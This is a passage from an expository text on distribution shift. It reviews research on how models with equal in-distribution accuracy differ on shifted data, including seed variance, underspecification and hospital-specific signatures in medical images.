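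*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten methods for predicting OOD performance from unlabelled data, using 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted datasets. The methods use signs such as agreement, a model's confidence, or whether its answer stays the same when the image is altered slightly. For each dataset, the paper measured the rank correlation between predicted scores and true accuracies, which is 1 if a method puts the models in the right order and −1 if it reverses them. On Waterbirds, CelebA and CheXpert (a collection of chest X-rays), the OOD test data were a single group chosen as the worst: waterbirds on land, blond men, and women who were ill, respectively.

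| OOD test data | Average rank correlation | Methods above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 images | 0.746 | 9 of 10 |
| Objects in new surroundings (NICO++) | 0.705 | 9 of 10 |
| Waterbirds | 0.059 | 1 of 10 |
| CelebA | 0.042 | 0 of 10 |
| CheXpert | −0.248 | 1 of 10 |

The methods did well on NICO++, so a change of background alone doesn't make them fail. Yu and colleagues suggest that overconfidence causes the problem on the last three datasets. A model that has learned to associate blond hair with women can be very confident that a blond man isn't blond, and methods based on confidence then overestimate the model's accuracy.

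Some of the failures probably have a simpler cause, which is a change in the mix of labels. A method called COT compares the labels a model predicts on the new data with the true labels in the ID validation data, and treats a large difference as a sign of low accuracy. But the OOD test data for Waterbirds contain only waterbirds. A perfect model would predict "waterbird" every time, unlike the mix of labels in the validation data, so COT would wrongly estimate that its accuracy is low. COT's rank correlation was −0.96 on Waterbirds, compared with 0.98 on the corrupted CIFAR-10 images.

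Yu and colleagues also tested five methods that don't need a mix of labels on each class of PACS separately. Their average rank correlation was between 0.64 and 0.79, depending on the class. The same methods average about 0.29 on Waterbirds, 0.28 on CelebA and −0.50 on CheXpert. These methods therefore don't necessarily fail when the test data has only one label, and Yu and colleagues conclude that spurious correlations play a key role in the failures. However, the comparison isn't controlled, because PACS also differs from the other datasets in its images, number of classes and type of shift.

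## Repeated training runs with equal in-distribution accuracy

The models on a plot of OOD against ID accuracy usually differ in architecture, size or training method. To find out how much OOD accuracy varies without these differences, researchers train the same network many times:

1. Fix the training data, the architecture and all the settings.
2. Train the network repeatedly, changing only the seed.
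3. Test every run on the same ID and OOD test sets, and compare how widely the accuracies spread on each.

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, found that changes much smaller than a new seed have almost the same effect. He trained pairs of CIFAR-10 networks from the same seed but multiplied a single initial weight in one network of each pair by 1.001. After long training, the paired networks disagreed on 5.14% of the test images, compared with 5.19% for networks with different seeds.

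### A hundred runs of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned all the weights of the language model BERT on MultiNLI 100 times. Every run started from the same pretrained weights, and the runs differed only in the initial weights of the new last layer and the order of the training examples.

ID accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%. On average, two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the 9,815 test pairs.

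The OOD test was HANS, a set of sentence pairs for testing whether a model relies on three shortcuts. Each shortcut is to assume that the first sentence entails the second because of the words they share. This often works in MultiNLI, where pairs with many shared words tend to be labeled entailment. The shortcuts give the right answer for some HANS pairs and the wrong answer for others. A model that always used them would score 100% on the first group and 0% on the second, while guessing would score 50% on both.

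| Shortcut: the second sentence follows if it... | Example where this fails | Accuracy where the shortcut works | Accuracy where it fails (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| uses only words from the first | "The doctor was paid by the actor" → "The doctor paid the actor" | 93–98% | 5–55% (28%) |
| is an unbroken string of words from the first | "The doctor near the actor danced" → "The actor danced" | 98–100% | 1–14% (5%) |
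| is a complete grammatical unit of the first | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" → "The artist slept" | 96–100% | 3–24% (13%) |

Accuracy varied most across runs on pairs that share words in a different order. When the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first, as in "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. No run scored above 4% on passive sentences like the one in the table.

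Every run scored 93% or above on the pairs where the word-overlap shortcut gives the right answer, so the better runs weren't just more reluctant to say that a sentence follows. But even the best run scored only 55% on the pairs where the shortcut fails. All 100 runs therefore relied on the shortcuts, and the seed affected how much.

### Underspecification

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models with about the same in-distribution performance.

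Their simplest example is a model of an epidemic with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average duration of infection D. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so data from the first weeks determine only this difference. The rate is 0.2 per day both when β = 0.4 per day and D = 5 days and when β = 0.25 per day and D = 20 days. Both versions fit the early data equally well, but about 15% of the population is infected at the peak in the first and about 48% in the second. The version a fitting procedure returns depends on the starting values for β and D.

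D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a conflict between ID accuracy and good performance after the shift. Colored MNIST is an example of conflict. The most accurate ID classifier has to use the colour, so repeated runs should all fail in the same way. With underspecification, some of the models with the highest ID accuracy may work well on the shifted data, but the training procedure does not favour them.

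To detect it, D'Amour and colleagues compared repeated runs on "stress tests", each of which checks a particular requirement. A stress test may score subgroups separately, use shifted data, or compare a model's outputs on inputs that differ in one respect. For image classification, they trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times. They also fine-tuned BiT, a larger network pretrained on about 300 million images, 30 times, varying the random seed and the method of initializing the last layer's weights. The table gives mean accuracies, with standard deviations across runs in brackets. The corruptions are ImageNet-C's at the highest severity, and ObjectNet contains photographs of objects in varied positions and settings.

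| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (ID) | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelation | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

If the accuracies are roughly normally distributed, the best and worst of 50 ResNet-50 runs would typically be about 11 points apart on pixelated images but only half a point apart on ordinary ones. The spread depends heavily on the type of shift and is small for changes in brightness. BiT, which was pretrained on far more images, still varied between runs, and on low-contrast images it varied more than ResNet-50.

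### Medical models

D'Amour and colleagues found a similar effect in a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They fine-tuned it ten times with different seeds and tested it on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. They measured AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen diseased eye a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one.

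AUC varied more between runs on the new camera than on the standard test set. Some of this was expected because the new camera had only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the standard set, but the spread was still larger after accounting for the difference in size (z = 2.47, one-sided p = 0.007). Risk estimates from two of the runs were also similarly reliable on the four familiar cameras but clearly differed in reliability on the new one.

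The evidence from a model for skin conditions is weaker. Across ten runs, accuracy on one of four skin types varied more than sampling noise would easily explain (p = 0.03). Four independent tests would produce at least one result this extreme by chance about 11% of the time. D'Amour and colleagues call these results exploratory.

They also trained 15 networks to predict acute kidney injury from hospital records, using five seeds for each of three network types. Clinicians often order extra blood tests for patients they are worried about, so the timing and selection of tests can predict the injury even though they don't measure kidney function. When the researchers shifted the recorded times and removed tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis, performance fell and varied more between networks. In a preliminary experiment, a network trained without the time stamps did as well on ID data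 as one trained with them, which supports underspecification over conflict.

### Why validation data cannot separate the runs

Choosing a model by its ID accuracy works only if the differences that matter after the shift also affect enough ID examples.

Suppose a word-overlap shortcut fails on 0.5% of ID sentence pairs. A run that is right on 60% of these pairs would gain only 0.3 points of ID accuracy over a run that is right on none. On a test set as large as McCoy and colleagues', the standard error is about 0.4 points, so the better run could easily score lower. The earlier cow classifier had the same problem near its ID optimum. If two models give the same answer on every ID example, even an unlimited ID test set can't separate them.

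D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT from scratch with five seeds and fine-tuned each copy 20 times on MultiNLI. Across the resulting models, the rank correlation between ID accuracy and accuracy on HANS was 0.07, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.14 to 0.27. The correlation was higher for some other stress tests, at about 0.4 for sentences with spelling errors. Both the pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed affected stress-test accuracy.

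The same design showed that reliance on a spurious feature can depend on the seed. In one task, a model decided whether a pronoun referred to a person named by occupation or to someone else. The grammar of each test sentence gave the answer, but a model could also use the pronoun's gender and the usual gender of people in that occupation. All 100 models had ID accuracies between 96.0% and 96.5%, but the correlation between their gender preferences and the share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier work had found a similar range, 0.31 to 0.55, across different types of model.

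### Real differences and sampling noise

Two equally good models will usually get slightly different scores on a finite test set. If a model's true accuracy is p and the test set has n independent examples, the standard error of its measured accuracy is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

At 80% accuracy on 1,000 examples, the standard error is 1.3 points. Even if each of 100 equally good models had its own random test set, the best and worst would be only about 6 points apart. A 10-point spread across seeds therefore reflects real differences between the models.

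In practice, runs are scored on the same examples, so they share part of the sampling error. An unusually hard test set lowers all their scores without affecting the differences between them. Suppose only one of two equally good models is right on 100 of the 1,000 examples, and on the rest both are right or both are wrong. The standard error of the difference between their scores is √100/1,000, or 1.0 point. With separate test sets it would be 1.8 points. The binomial formula therefore overstates how much the scores of equally good runs should vary.

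For the BERT runs, the formula gives a standard error of 0.37 points on MultiNLI and an expected range of about 1.9 points for 100 equally good models. The observed range was 1.2 points, so there is no clear evidence that any run was better on in-distribution data. On HANS, a range of 50 points is far too wide to be sampling noise.

Jordan trained a ResNet 60,000 times on CIFAR-10 to test whether differences in ID accuracy between runs carry over to new ID data. Accuracy averaged 94.42%, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 percentage points apart. He then split the test images into two halves. The quarter of runs that did best on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second. A developer who trained many times and kept the best-scoring run would gain almost nothing on new ID data.

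His explanation is that fully trained networks make nearly independent errors. Some images are hard for most runs, but a run that gets one image wrong is hardly more likely than other runs to get another wrong. If εᵢ is the share of runs that misclassify image i, independent errors would give a variance in test accuracy of

(1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ).

An image that every run gets right, or every run gets wrong, adds nothing to this sum. For the CIFAR-10 networks, the sum predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, close to the observed 0.149. The binomial formula overestimates the variance by a factor of about 2.5.

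Variance beyond this prediction indicates real differences between runs. Subtracting the predicted variance from the observed variance and multiplying the result by n/(n − 1) gives an unbiased estimate of the real variance. For CIFAR-10, the estimated real standard deviation is only 0.033 points.

Jordan applied the same method to 1,000 ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet with identical settings.

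| Test images | Estimated real standard deviation across runs |
|---|---|
| ImageNet (ID) | 0.034 points |
| ImageNet-V2 (rebuilt test set) | 0.071 points |
| ObjectNet | 0.179 points |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, cartoons and other renditions) | 0.181 points |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.257 points |

Run-to-run variation is therefore mostly noise on ordinary ID test sets but not on the shifted ones. D'Amour and colleagues similarly found that their ResNet-50 runs varied more on ObjectNet than they would have if errors had been randomly distributed among the runs (p = 0.002), but not on ImageNet (p = 0.203). These real differences are still small. Among 50 of Jordan's networks, the best and worst would differ by a little over 1 point on sketches, far less than the spread on HANS.

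Jordan doesn't know why these differences appear on shifted data, but his results agree with a theory that Cohen-Wang and colleagues developed for logistic regression. For example, if none of the training photographs contains snow, training doesn't change the model's weights for snow. Those weights keep their random initial values, which differ between seeds and affect predictions only when photographs contain snow.

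Some ID variation reflects real differences between runs. When Jordan fine-tuned a large version of BERT 1,000 times on a small set of paraphrases, the estimated real standard deviation on ID data was 2.08 points, compared with 0.21 for the smaller version, so repeating the training and keeping the best run would help with the larger model.

### Vertical spreads and inverse correlations

Runs with equal ID accuracy but different OOD accuracy form a vertical line when OOD accuracy is plotted against ID accuracy. The large differences in OOD accuracy between seeds on Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue slides, are therefore not enough to show that higher ID accuracy comes with lower OOD accuracy. Testing for that requires models whose ID accuracies clearly differ.

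We can't learn much about the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy from repeated runs, because the differences in their measured ID accuracy are mostly noise. In Jordan's ImageNet experiment, R² between accuracy on ImageNet and on each shifted set was below 0.01. But the observed standard deviation on ImageNet was 0.118 percentage points and the real one was 0.034, so only about 8% of the variance in measured ID accuracy was real. Even if real ID accuracy perfectly predicted OOD accuracy, R² could not have exceeded about 0.08.

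If a training procedure is underspecified, a developer may be able to find a robust model without giving up ID accuracy by adding a requirement, such as a minimum score on a stress test. One stress test is unlikely to be enough, however. Among the 100 BERT models in D'Amour and colleagues' study, accuracies on different stress tests were usually only weakly correlated, so a seed that produced a good score on one test often produced an ordinary score on another.

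### Language models that learn different rules

According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues found that the 100 BERT runs McCoy and colleagues trained with different seeds fall into two groups. One group did relatively well on the word-overlap examples in HANS, while the other failed badly. The groups also occupy separate low-loss regions of weight space.

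Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, studied how training runs with equal in-distribution (ID) accuracy can differ in out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, using small language models trained from scratch on artificial English. The models learned to turn statements into questions. In "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", "does" is both the first auxiliary verb and the main one, so a model can form the right question by following either rule: move the first auxiliary to the front, or move the main one. All the training and ID test questions were of this kind. In the OOD statement "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the first auxiliary is "doesn't", but the right question requires moving the main auxiliary, "does". A model that always moves the first auxiliary therefore scores 100% ID and 0% OOD, while one that always moves the main auxiliary scores 100%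 on both.

The models also practised copying statements, and Qin and colleagues varied those statements while keeping the questions the same. They trained 50 seeds on each version, and every run reached 100% ID accuracy. None of the 50 seeds learned the correct rule when the copied statements never had a clause interrupting the main sentence, as "who doesn't sing" does above, but most did when all of them had one. On some mixtures of the two kinds, runs with stable OOD accuracy ended near 0% or 100%, while others swung between high and low OOD accuracy during training even though their ID accuracy stayed constant. Part of the spread across seeds may therefore depend on when training stops.

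When all the copied statements had interrupting clauses, runs were unstable with about 5 to 20 distinct sentence structures but reliably learned the correct rule with 50 or more. The training data influenced both which rule the models learned and how much the outcome depended on the seed.

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) found similar clusters among 270 small Transformers, the type of network used in most language models, trained to accept or reject strings of brackets. A model could classify the ID strings correctly either by checking that they had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets or by checking that the brackets were properly nested. The OOD strings had equal numbers of each but were not properly nested, so the two rules gave different answers. All the models had at least 99% ID accuracy, and on the OOD strings most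 followed either one rule or the other.

A third, smaller cluster classified OOD strings by their first bracket alone. This rule would misclassify half of the rejected ID strings, so these models can't have used it on ID data. They all had one layer and were trained without weight decay (a penalty on large weights). Depth, width and weight decay varied along with the seed, so the 270 models don't isolate the effect of the seed. But models with two or three layers could learn either main rule, depending on their settings and seed.

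Li and colleagues could often tell which rule a model would follow on out-of-distribution (OOD) strings by examining its internal activity on in-distribution (ID) strings. Models with components that tracked the nesting in ID strings usually applied the nesting rule to OOD strings. Internal activity on ID data can therefore help distinguish models with equal ID accuracy.

These experiments used small models and tasks designed to allow two rules. *PolyPythias* (2025), a study of 50 pretraining runs of larger language models, found that models of the same size had mostly consistent accuracy across seeds on four standard benchmarks. The only two outliers were runs of the 410-million-parameter model, and both had sudden spikes in training loss, so a developer could have noticed the problem without testing on shifted data. But consistent scores on these benchmarks don't rule out differences on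 other data, since the BERT runs were also consistent until McCoy and colleagues tested them on HANS.

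## Pathology slides and X-rays from new hospitals

Camelyon17-WILDS, a set of tissue images from five hospitals in the Netherlands, was one of the exceptions to the linear trend in the 2021 experiments. Pathologists stain thin slices of tissue to make the cells visible and then scan the slides. Hospitals differ in their stains, scanners and patients, so images from a new hospital differ from those a model was trained on. These differences occur naturally, rather than through deliberately added misleading features or image corruption.

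*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) cuts 50 slides of lymph nodes from breast cancer patients into patches of 96 by 96 pixels. The model must tell whether the central 32 by 32 pixels of a patch contain any tumour. This is true of half the patches, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The table gives the accuracy of a DenseNet-121, a common type of deep network, trained with ERM and ten different seeds.

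| Data | Hospitals | Slides | Patches | Mean accuracy (standard deviation across seeds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | First three | 30 | 302,436 | |
| ID validation | First three | The same 30 | 33,560 | 93.2% (5.2) |
| OOD validation | Fourth | 10 | 34,904 | 84.9% (3.1) |
| OOD test | Fifth | 10 | 85,054 | 70.3% (6.4) |

Accuracy at the fifth hospital has a standard deviation of 6.4 points across runs, so the best and worst of ten runs would typically be about 20 points apart. Koh and colleagues chose this hospital for the test because its patches looked the most distinctive, so the 23-point drop from ID accuracy isn't an estimate of the drop at a typical new hospital. The drop at the fourth hospital was 8 points, which is somewhat low because they stopped each run when accuracy there was highest.

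Much of the drop in accuracy at the fifth hospital came from the distribution shift rather than from harder patches. When Koh and colleagues moved one of the hospital's ten slides into the training data and tested on the other nine, mean accuracy rose from 71.0% to 82.9%.

Three methods designed to handle distribution shifts did no better than ERM. CORAL, which encourages a network to learn features with similar statistics at every training hospital, had the highest ID accuracy (95.4%) and tied for the highest accuracy at the fourth hospital (86.2%), but it had the lowest at the fifth (59.5%). Some runs did well at every hospital, but a developer couldn't have identified them from the training and validation data.

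The ID validation patches come from the training slides, and neighbouring patches overlap by two-thirds, so a validation patch can share most of its pixels with a training patch. High ID accuracy therefore shows that the network handles familiar slides, but not necessarily new patients at the same hospitals.

### Testing explanations for the scatter

Miller and colleagues plotted OOD accuracy against ID accuracy on this dataset for many architectures and for simpler random-features models. Among models with 95% ID accuracy, OOD accuracy ranged from about 50% to 95%. They then tried several changes to bring the points closer to a line.

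| Models | R², single runs | R², averages over ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| From scratch, stopped at the best ID validation accuracy | | 0.77 |
| From scratch, stopped at the best OOD validation accuracy | | 0.46 |
| Pretrained on ImageNet | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| Trained with altered colours | 0.77 | 0.95 |

Averaging over ten seeds did not reduce the scatter among the models trained from scratch. Averaging ten runs cuts seed noise to about a third, so if seeds caused most of the scatter, it should have shrunk. The models must also differ in more systematic ways. Teney and colleagues later reported runs on this dataset in which OOD accuracy falls as ID accuracy rises.

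Pretraining on ImageNet didn't tighten the trend either, but randomly changing the colours of the training patches did. Miller and colleagues did this to imitate the differences between hospitals. It raised average OOD accuracy and greatly reduced its spread, though accuracy still fluctuated widely between single runs. This is the best evidence in their study that colour is part of the problem. They caution that all the models trained this way had fairly high ID accuracy, so the trend might not extend to weaker models.

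Stopping training early also strengthened the trend, but only when ID accuracy determined the stopping point. Miller and colleagues didn't establish why early stopping strengthened the trend on the tissue slides. It also restored a positive trend in Sanyal and colleagues' satellite experiment, where it kept networks from memorizing wrong labels.

The test set could also be a cause. Its 85,054 patches come from only ten slides, and patches from one slide share the same tissue, stain and scan. For a model with 70% accuracy, the standard error is therefore somewhere between 0.16 and about 14 points. The lower figure assumes that the patches are independent. The higher one assumes that the model gets either every patch on a slide right or every one wrong, which would make the test only as informative as ten independent examples.

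Miller and colleagues tested this idea on photographs of aeroplanes and cats from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2, where the linear trend is normally strong:

1. Choose k images from each class.
2. Make many altered copies of each until there are 10,000 test images.
3. Plot the models' accuracies on these test sets as before.

The linear fit was very poor with one or two distinct test images per class. It became much better with 100 or 500, and R² rose from 0.66 to 0.94. Repetition in the training data mattered far less, since R² was still 0.89 with only two distinct training images per class. Near-duplicate test images can therefore produce scatter like that on Camelyon17-WILDS. The experiment used photographs and artificial duplicates, so it doesn't show how much of the scatter on the slides comes from near-duplicates.

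Koh and colleagues included equal numbers of tumour and normal patches from each hospital, so recognizing the hospital doesn't help a network predict the label. The network could still learn a colour cue that works only at the training hospitals. For example, if tumour patches there are usually darker, it may classify any dark patch as tumour, and then fail at a hospital where normal tissue is dark too. Individual slides may also contain more patches of one class, which would let a network use a slide's appearance to predict the label.

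### Hospital signatures in tissue slides

Most medical collections aren't balanced in this way, so recognizing the hospital can help predict the label. Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, studied this in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public archive with slides from many hospitals. They used data from more than 3,000 patients with six types of cancer.

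They first trained a network to identify the hospital that had submitted a slide. Its average AUC was between 0.964 and 0.998, depending on the cancer (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). A second network, given only clinical facts such as age and tumour stage, averaged 0.623. Differences between the hospitals' patients therefore seem to explain only a small part of the first network's performance.

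Pathologists often use colour normalization, which adjusts slides to a common colour range. It made hospitals harder to recognize, but the AUC for recognizing them stayed above 0.85 with every method and every cancer. Texture, the way the brightness of neighbouring pixels varies together, also differs between hospitals, and normalization had little effect on it.

To separate staining from biology, Howard and colleagues took 69 breast cancer slides from a single hospital and randomly picked 23 as targets for a network to identify. They artificially changed the staining of some or all of the targets. When all 23 were changed, the network identified them perfectly, and its AUC was still at least 0.934 after colour normalization. These values are similar to those for identifying real hospitals, so technical differences in staining and scanning could account for most of the hospital signature.

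Howard and colleagues then measured how much the signature inflates reported accuracy. In threefold cross-validation, a developer splits the data into three parts and tests on each part a model trained on the other two. Ordinarily, slides from one hospital can be in both the training and test data, so the result is an ID score. They compared ordinary cross-validation with a version that keeps each hospital's slides in one part, so that every test slide comes from a hospital absent from training.

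| What the network predicts | AUC, hospitals mixed | AUC, hospitals kept apart |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic ancestry, breast cancer | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| Genetic ancestry, colorectal cancer | 0.883 | 0.795 |
| Mucinous tumour type, colorectal cancer | 0.788 | 0.712 |
| *RHOA* mutation, head and neck cancer | 0.733 | 0.470 |
| *ALK* gene fusion, squamous lung cancer | 0.678 | 0.404 |
| Three years without progression, squamous lung cancer | 0.589 | 0.485 |

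Networks could predict 56 of 58 patient and tumour characteristics when the training and test sets shared hospitals. When the sets had no hospitals in common, AUC fell for 51 of these, and 20 were no longer detectable. The average drop in AUC over all 58 was 0.069. AUC fell little or not at all for most characteristics that pathologists can see under the microscope, such as tumour grade.

The ID score didn't show which predictions would still work at other hospitals. Ancestry in breast cancer and mucinous type in colorectal cancer had almost the same AUC when hospitals were mixed, but only mucinous type was still detectable at other hospitals. Some of the largest drops are less certain because several of the mutations are rare, so chance affects their scores more.

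Howard and colleagues also used ancestry to check whether the networks relied on signs of which hospital a slide came from. The University of Chicago was the only hospital in the breast cancer data where most patients had African ancestry. Networks trained with Chicago slides wrongly assigned African ancestry to tissue from the hospital's European patients more often than networks trained without them. This would be expected if the networks had learned to associate the hospital's staining with African ancestry. The comparison used many image tiles but only 20 patients, three of them with European ancestry.

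### Hospital markers in chest X-rays

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found a similar problem in 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. At Mount Sinai Hospital, 34.2% of the X-rays were labelled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% in the Indiana network. A neural network trained to recognize the hospital system was right on more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH test images.

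One clue to an image's source was the metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right, which looked different at each hospital. The network could also identify the source without it. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% confidence.

They then trained networks to detect pneumonia and measured AUC on familiar and unfamiliar hospitals.

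| Training data | AUC on the same source | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The AUC of 0.931 is misleading. The network trained on both sources scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone, about the same as the networks trained on one source. Its higher score on the combined images came from comparing patients across the two sources. About 91% of the pneumonia cases were from Mount Sinai and 80% of the images without pneumonia were from NIH, so ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image gives an AUC of 0.861 without using any signs of pneumonia.

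Even so, the network with the highest ID score also did best at Indiana, perhaps because it was trained on more data. To isolate the effect of the hospital shortcut, Zech and colleagues built five training sets of the same size, each with 10,000 patients from each source and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. They varied only how the pneumonia cases were split between the two hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on the same two sources | AUC at Indiana |
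|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

Here the ranking reverses completely. Models trained on data where the hospital was more informative had higher ID scores and lower scores at Indiana. As with the cow classifiers, the sign of the correlation depends on how the models differ.

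There are two reasons for caution. The ID test data changed along with the training data, so the five networks in the first column weren't all tested on the same distribution. The Indiana data also contained only 39 cases of pneumonia, and the 95% confidence intervals for the best and worst scores there overlap (0.645–0.819 and 0.552–0.730).

Training and testing within one hospital doesn't necessarily remove the problem. A network distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency department X-rays without error on 6,254 test images. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and had different pneumonia rates (41.1% and 32.8%), so a network could use the scanner as a clue to the diagnosis.

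### Finding the cause with only a few hospitals

These studies give strong evidence that accuracy can fall at new hospitals, but the feature responsible is harder to identify because hospitals differ in many ways at once. Mount Sinai's patients were on average 13 to 16 years older than those in the other two groups, and most of its images came from portable scanners used for patients too ill to move. Its X-rays also had looser labels, because the software that read the radiologists' reports counted pneumonia as present even when the radiologist only mentioned it as a possibility. Any of these differences could change a network's score at another hospital, even if the network didn't rely on a shortcut.

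Camelyon17-WILDS has hundreds of thousands of patches but only one test hospital, so any property that sets this hospital apart from the other four is a possible cause. Adding patches doesn't solve this. Researchers can learn more by changing only one property of the images.

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) tested networks that detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays on images from outside the training collections. Several published networks had been trained on infected patients from one collection and uninfected patients from another, so any difference between the collections also predicted the disease. They reproduced this setup with 408 positive images, gathered mostly from scientific publications, and 112,120 negative images from the NIH. The networks did well on held-out images from these collections but lost half their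 predictive performance on X-rays from Valencia in Spain.

They checked several explanations for the loss:

- **Model complexity.** A logistic regression on fixed features and a simpler network lost as much as the original.
- **Different definitions of the disease.** The loss persisted when they counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.
- **Markers on the image.** Exchanging the left–right markers of a positive and a negative X-ray moved the network's predictions towards the disease status that usually went with each marker. The effect was larger than that of exchanging random patches of the same size.
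- **Position of the patient.** Moving the collarbones to the top edge of an image raised the predicted odds of COVID-19.

Exchanging the markers changed nothing else in the image, so it shows that the networks used them. It doesn't show how much of the performance loss they caused.

Performance again dropped sharply on the other collection even when DeGrave and colleagues trained networks on positive and negative X-rays from a single region, Valencia.

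Good accuracy at a new hospital can also be misleading. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognize a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both collections, and that some differences in patient position were the same in both. A network that uses such a clue may stay accurate at the new hospital without detecting the disease, but the same clue may fail at a third hospital.

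### Pathology foundation models

Since about 2024, developers have built many pathology systems on foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on slides, usually without diagnostic labels. The model turns each patch of a slide into a list of numbers called an embedding, and developers train a small classifier on the embeddings for each task. If the embeddings reflect the hospital more strongly than the tissue, every classifier trained on them may have the same problem.

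de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, measured this with 2,000 patches covering five cancer types and five medical centres. For each patch they found the 50 patches with the most similar embeddings and calculated

robustness index = (number of neighbours with the same cancer type) / (number of neighbours from the same centre),

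with both numbers added up over all patches. If an average patch has 30 neighbours with its cancer type and 40 from its centre, the index is 0.75. Only one of ten models, Virchow2, scored above 1, with 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74.

A simple classifier on Phikon-v2's embeddings identified the centre with 99.3% accuracy and the cancer type with 83.0%. For UNI, another of the models, the figures were 95.6% and 71.3%. Models whose embeddings gave higher accuracy on cancer type also tended to give higher accuracy on centre. de Jong and colleagues therefore questioned whether the higher cancer-type accuracy would hold at new centres. This comparison did not test that, because its training and test patches came from the same five centres.

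Their analysis of errors shows how the centre can affect a diagnosis. They used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a patch the most common label among the training patches most similar to it. When the classifier gave the wrong cancer type, they examined the similar patches that had led to the error. If the centre had no influence, a fifth of these would come from the same centre as the misclassified patch. With Phikon-v2, over 95% of the closest ones did. For example, the classifier could mistake a colon patch for breast tissue because the patch resembled breast patches from the same hospital.

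Larger comparisons have given similar results. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), Kömen and colleagues tested 20 foundation models and found robustness scores from 0.463 to 0.877, with none fully robust. Models pretrained on more data tended to score higher (rank correlation 0.692). Normalizing the stains and correcting the embeddings for differences between centres did not eliminate the drops in accuracy across centres.

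The strength of these centre effects seems to be a fairly stable property of each model. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) ranked 20 models by robustness on three benchmarks, and the rankings had a correlation of about 0.90. *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (2025) measured how tightly the embeddings from each centre cluster together and compared the results with the robustness index.

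An embedding can encode which centre a slide came from without a classifier using that information. Kirichenko and colleagues showed on Waterbirds that the weights of the last layer can determine whether a network relies on the background. *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026) tested whether whole-slide classifiers rely on the centre by making it increasingly predictive of the label in the training data. Most combinations of foundation model and slide classifier became much less accurate as this correlation grew. Two models trained on both images and text, CONCH and KEEP, remained accurate on breast cancer slides even when the correlation was strong. The size of the drop in accuracy also depended on how patches were combined into a prediction for the whole slide.

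Foundation models still improve on earlier networks. Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, compared twelve of them with ordinary ResNets under eleven realistic image changes and on test data chosen to differ from the training data. The foundation models were consistently more robust and generalized better. Increasing model size alone brought diminishing returns, and some mid-sized models performed as well as or better than larger ones.

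Further training can make the embeddings less dependent on the centre. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) applied it to ten models and evaluated them on PathoROB, a benchmark with 28 tissue and cancer classes from 34 centres. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that its method raised the average robustness index on PathoROB by between 0.048 and 0.366 for every model tested, and brought most models close to 0.9. A higher index means that the neighbours of a patch depend more on its tissue and less on its hospital, but the index does not directly measure accuracy at a new hospital. However, patches from The Cancer Genome Atlas had slightly fewer neighbours of their own class after the training.

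## Wildlife photographs from new camera-trap sites

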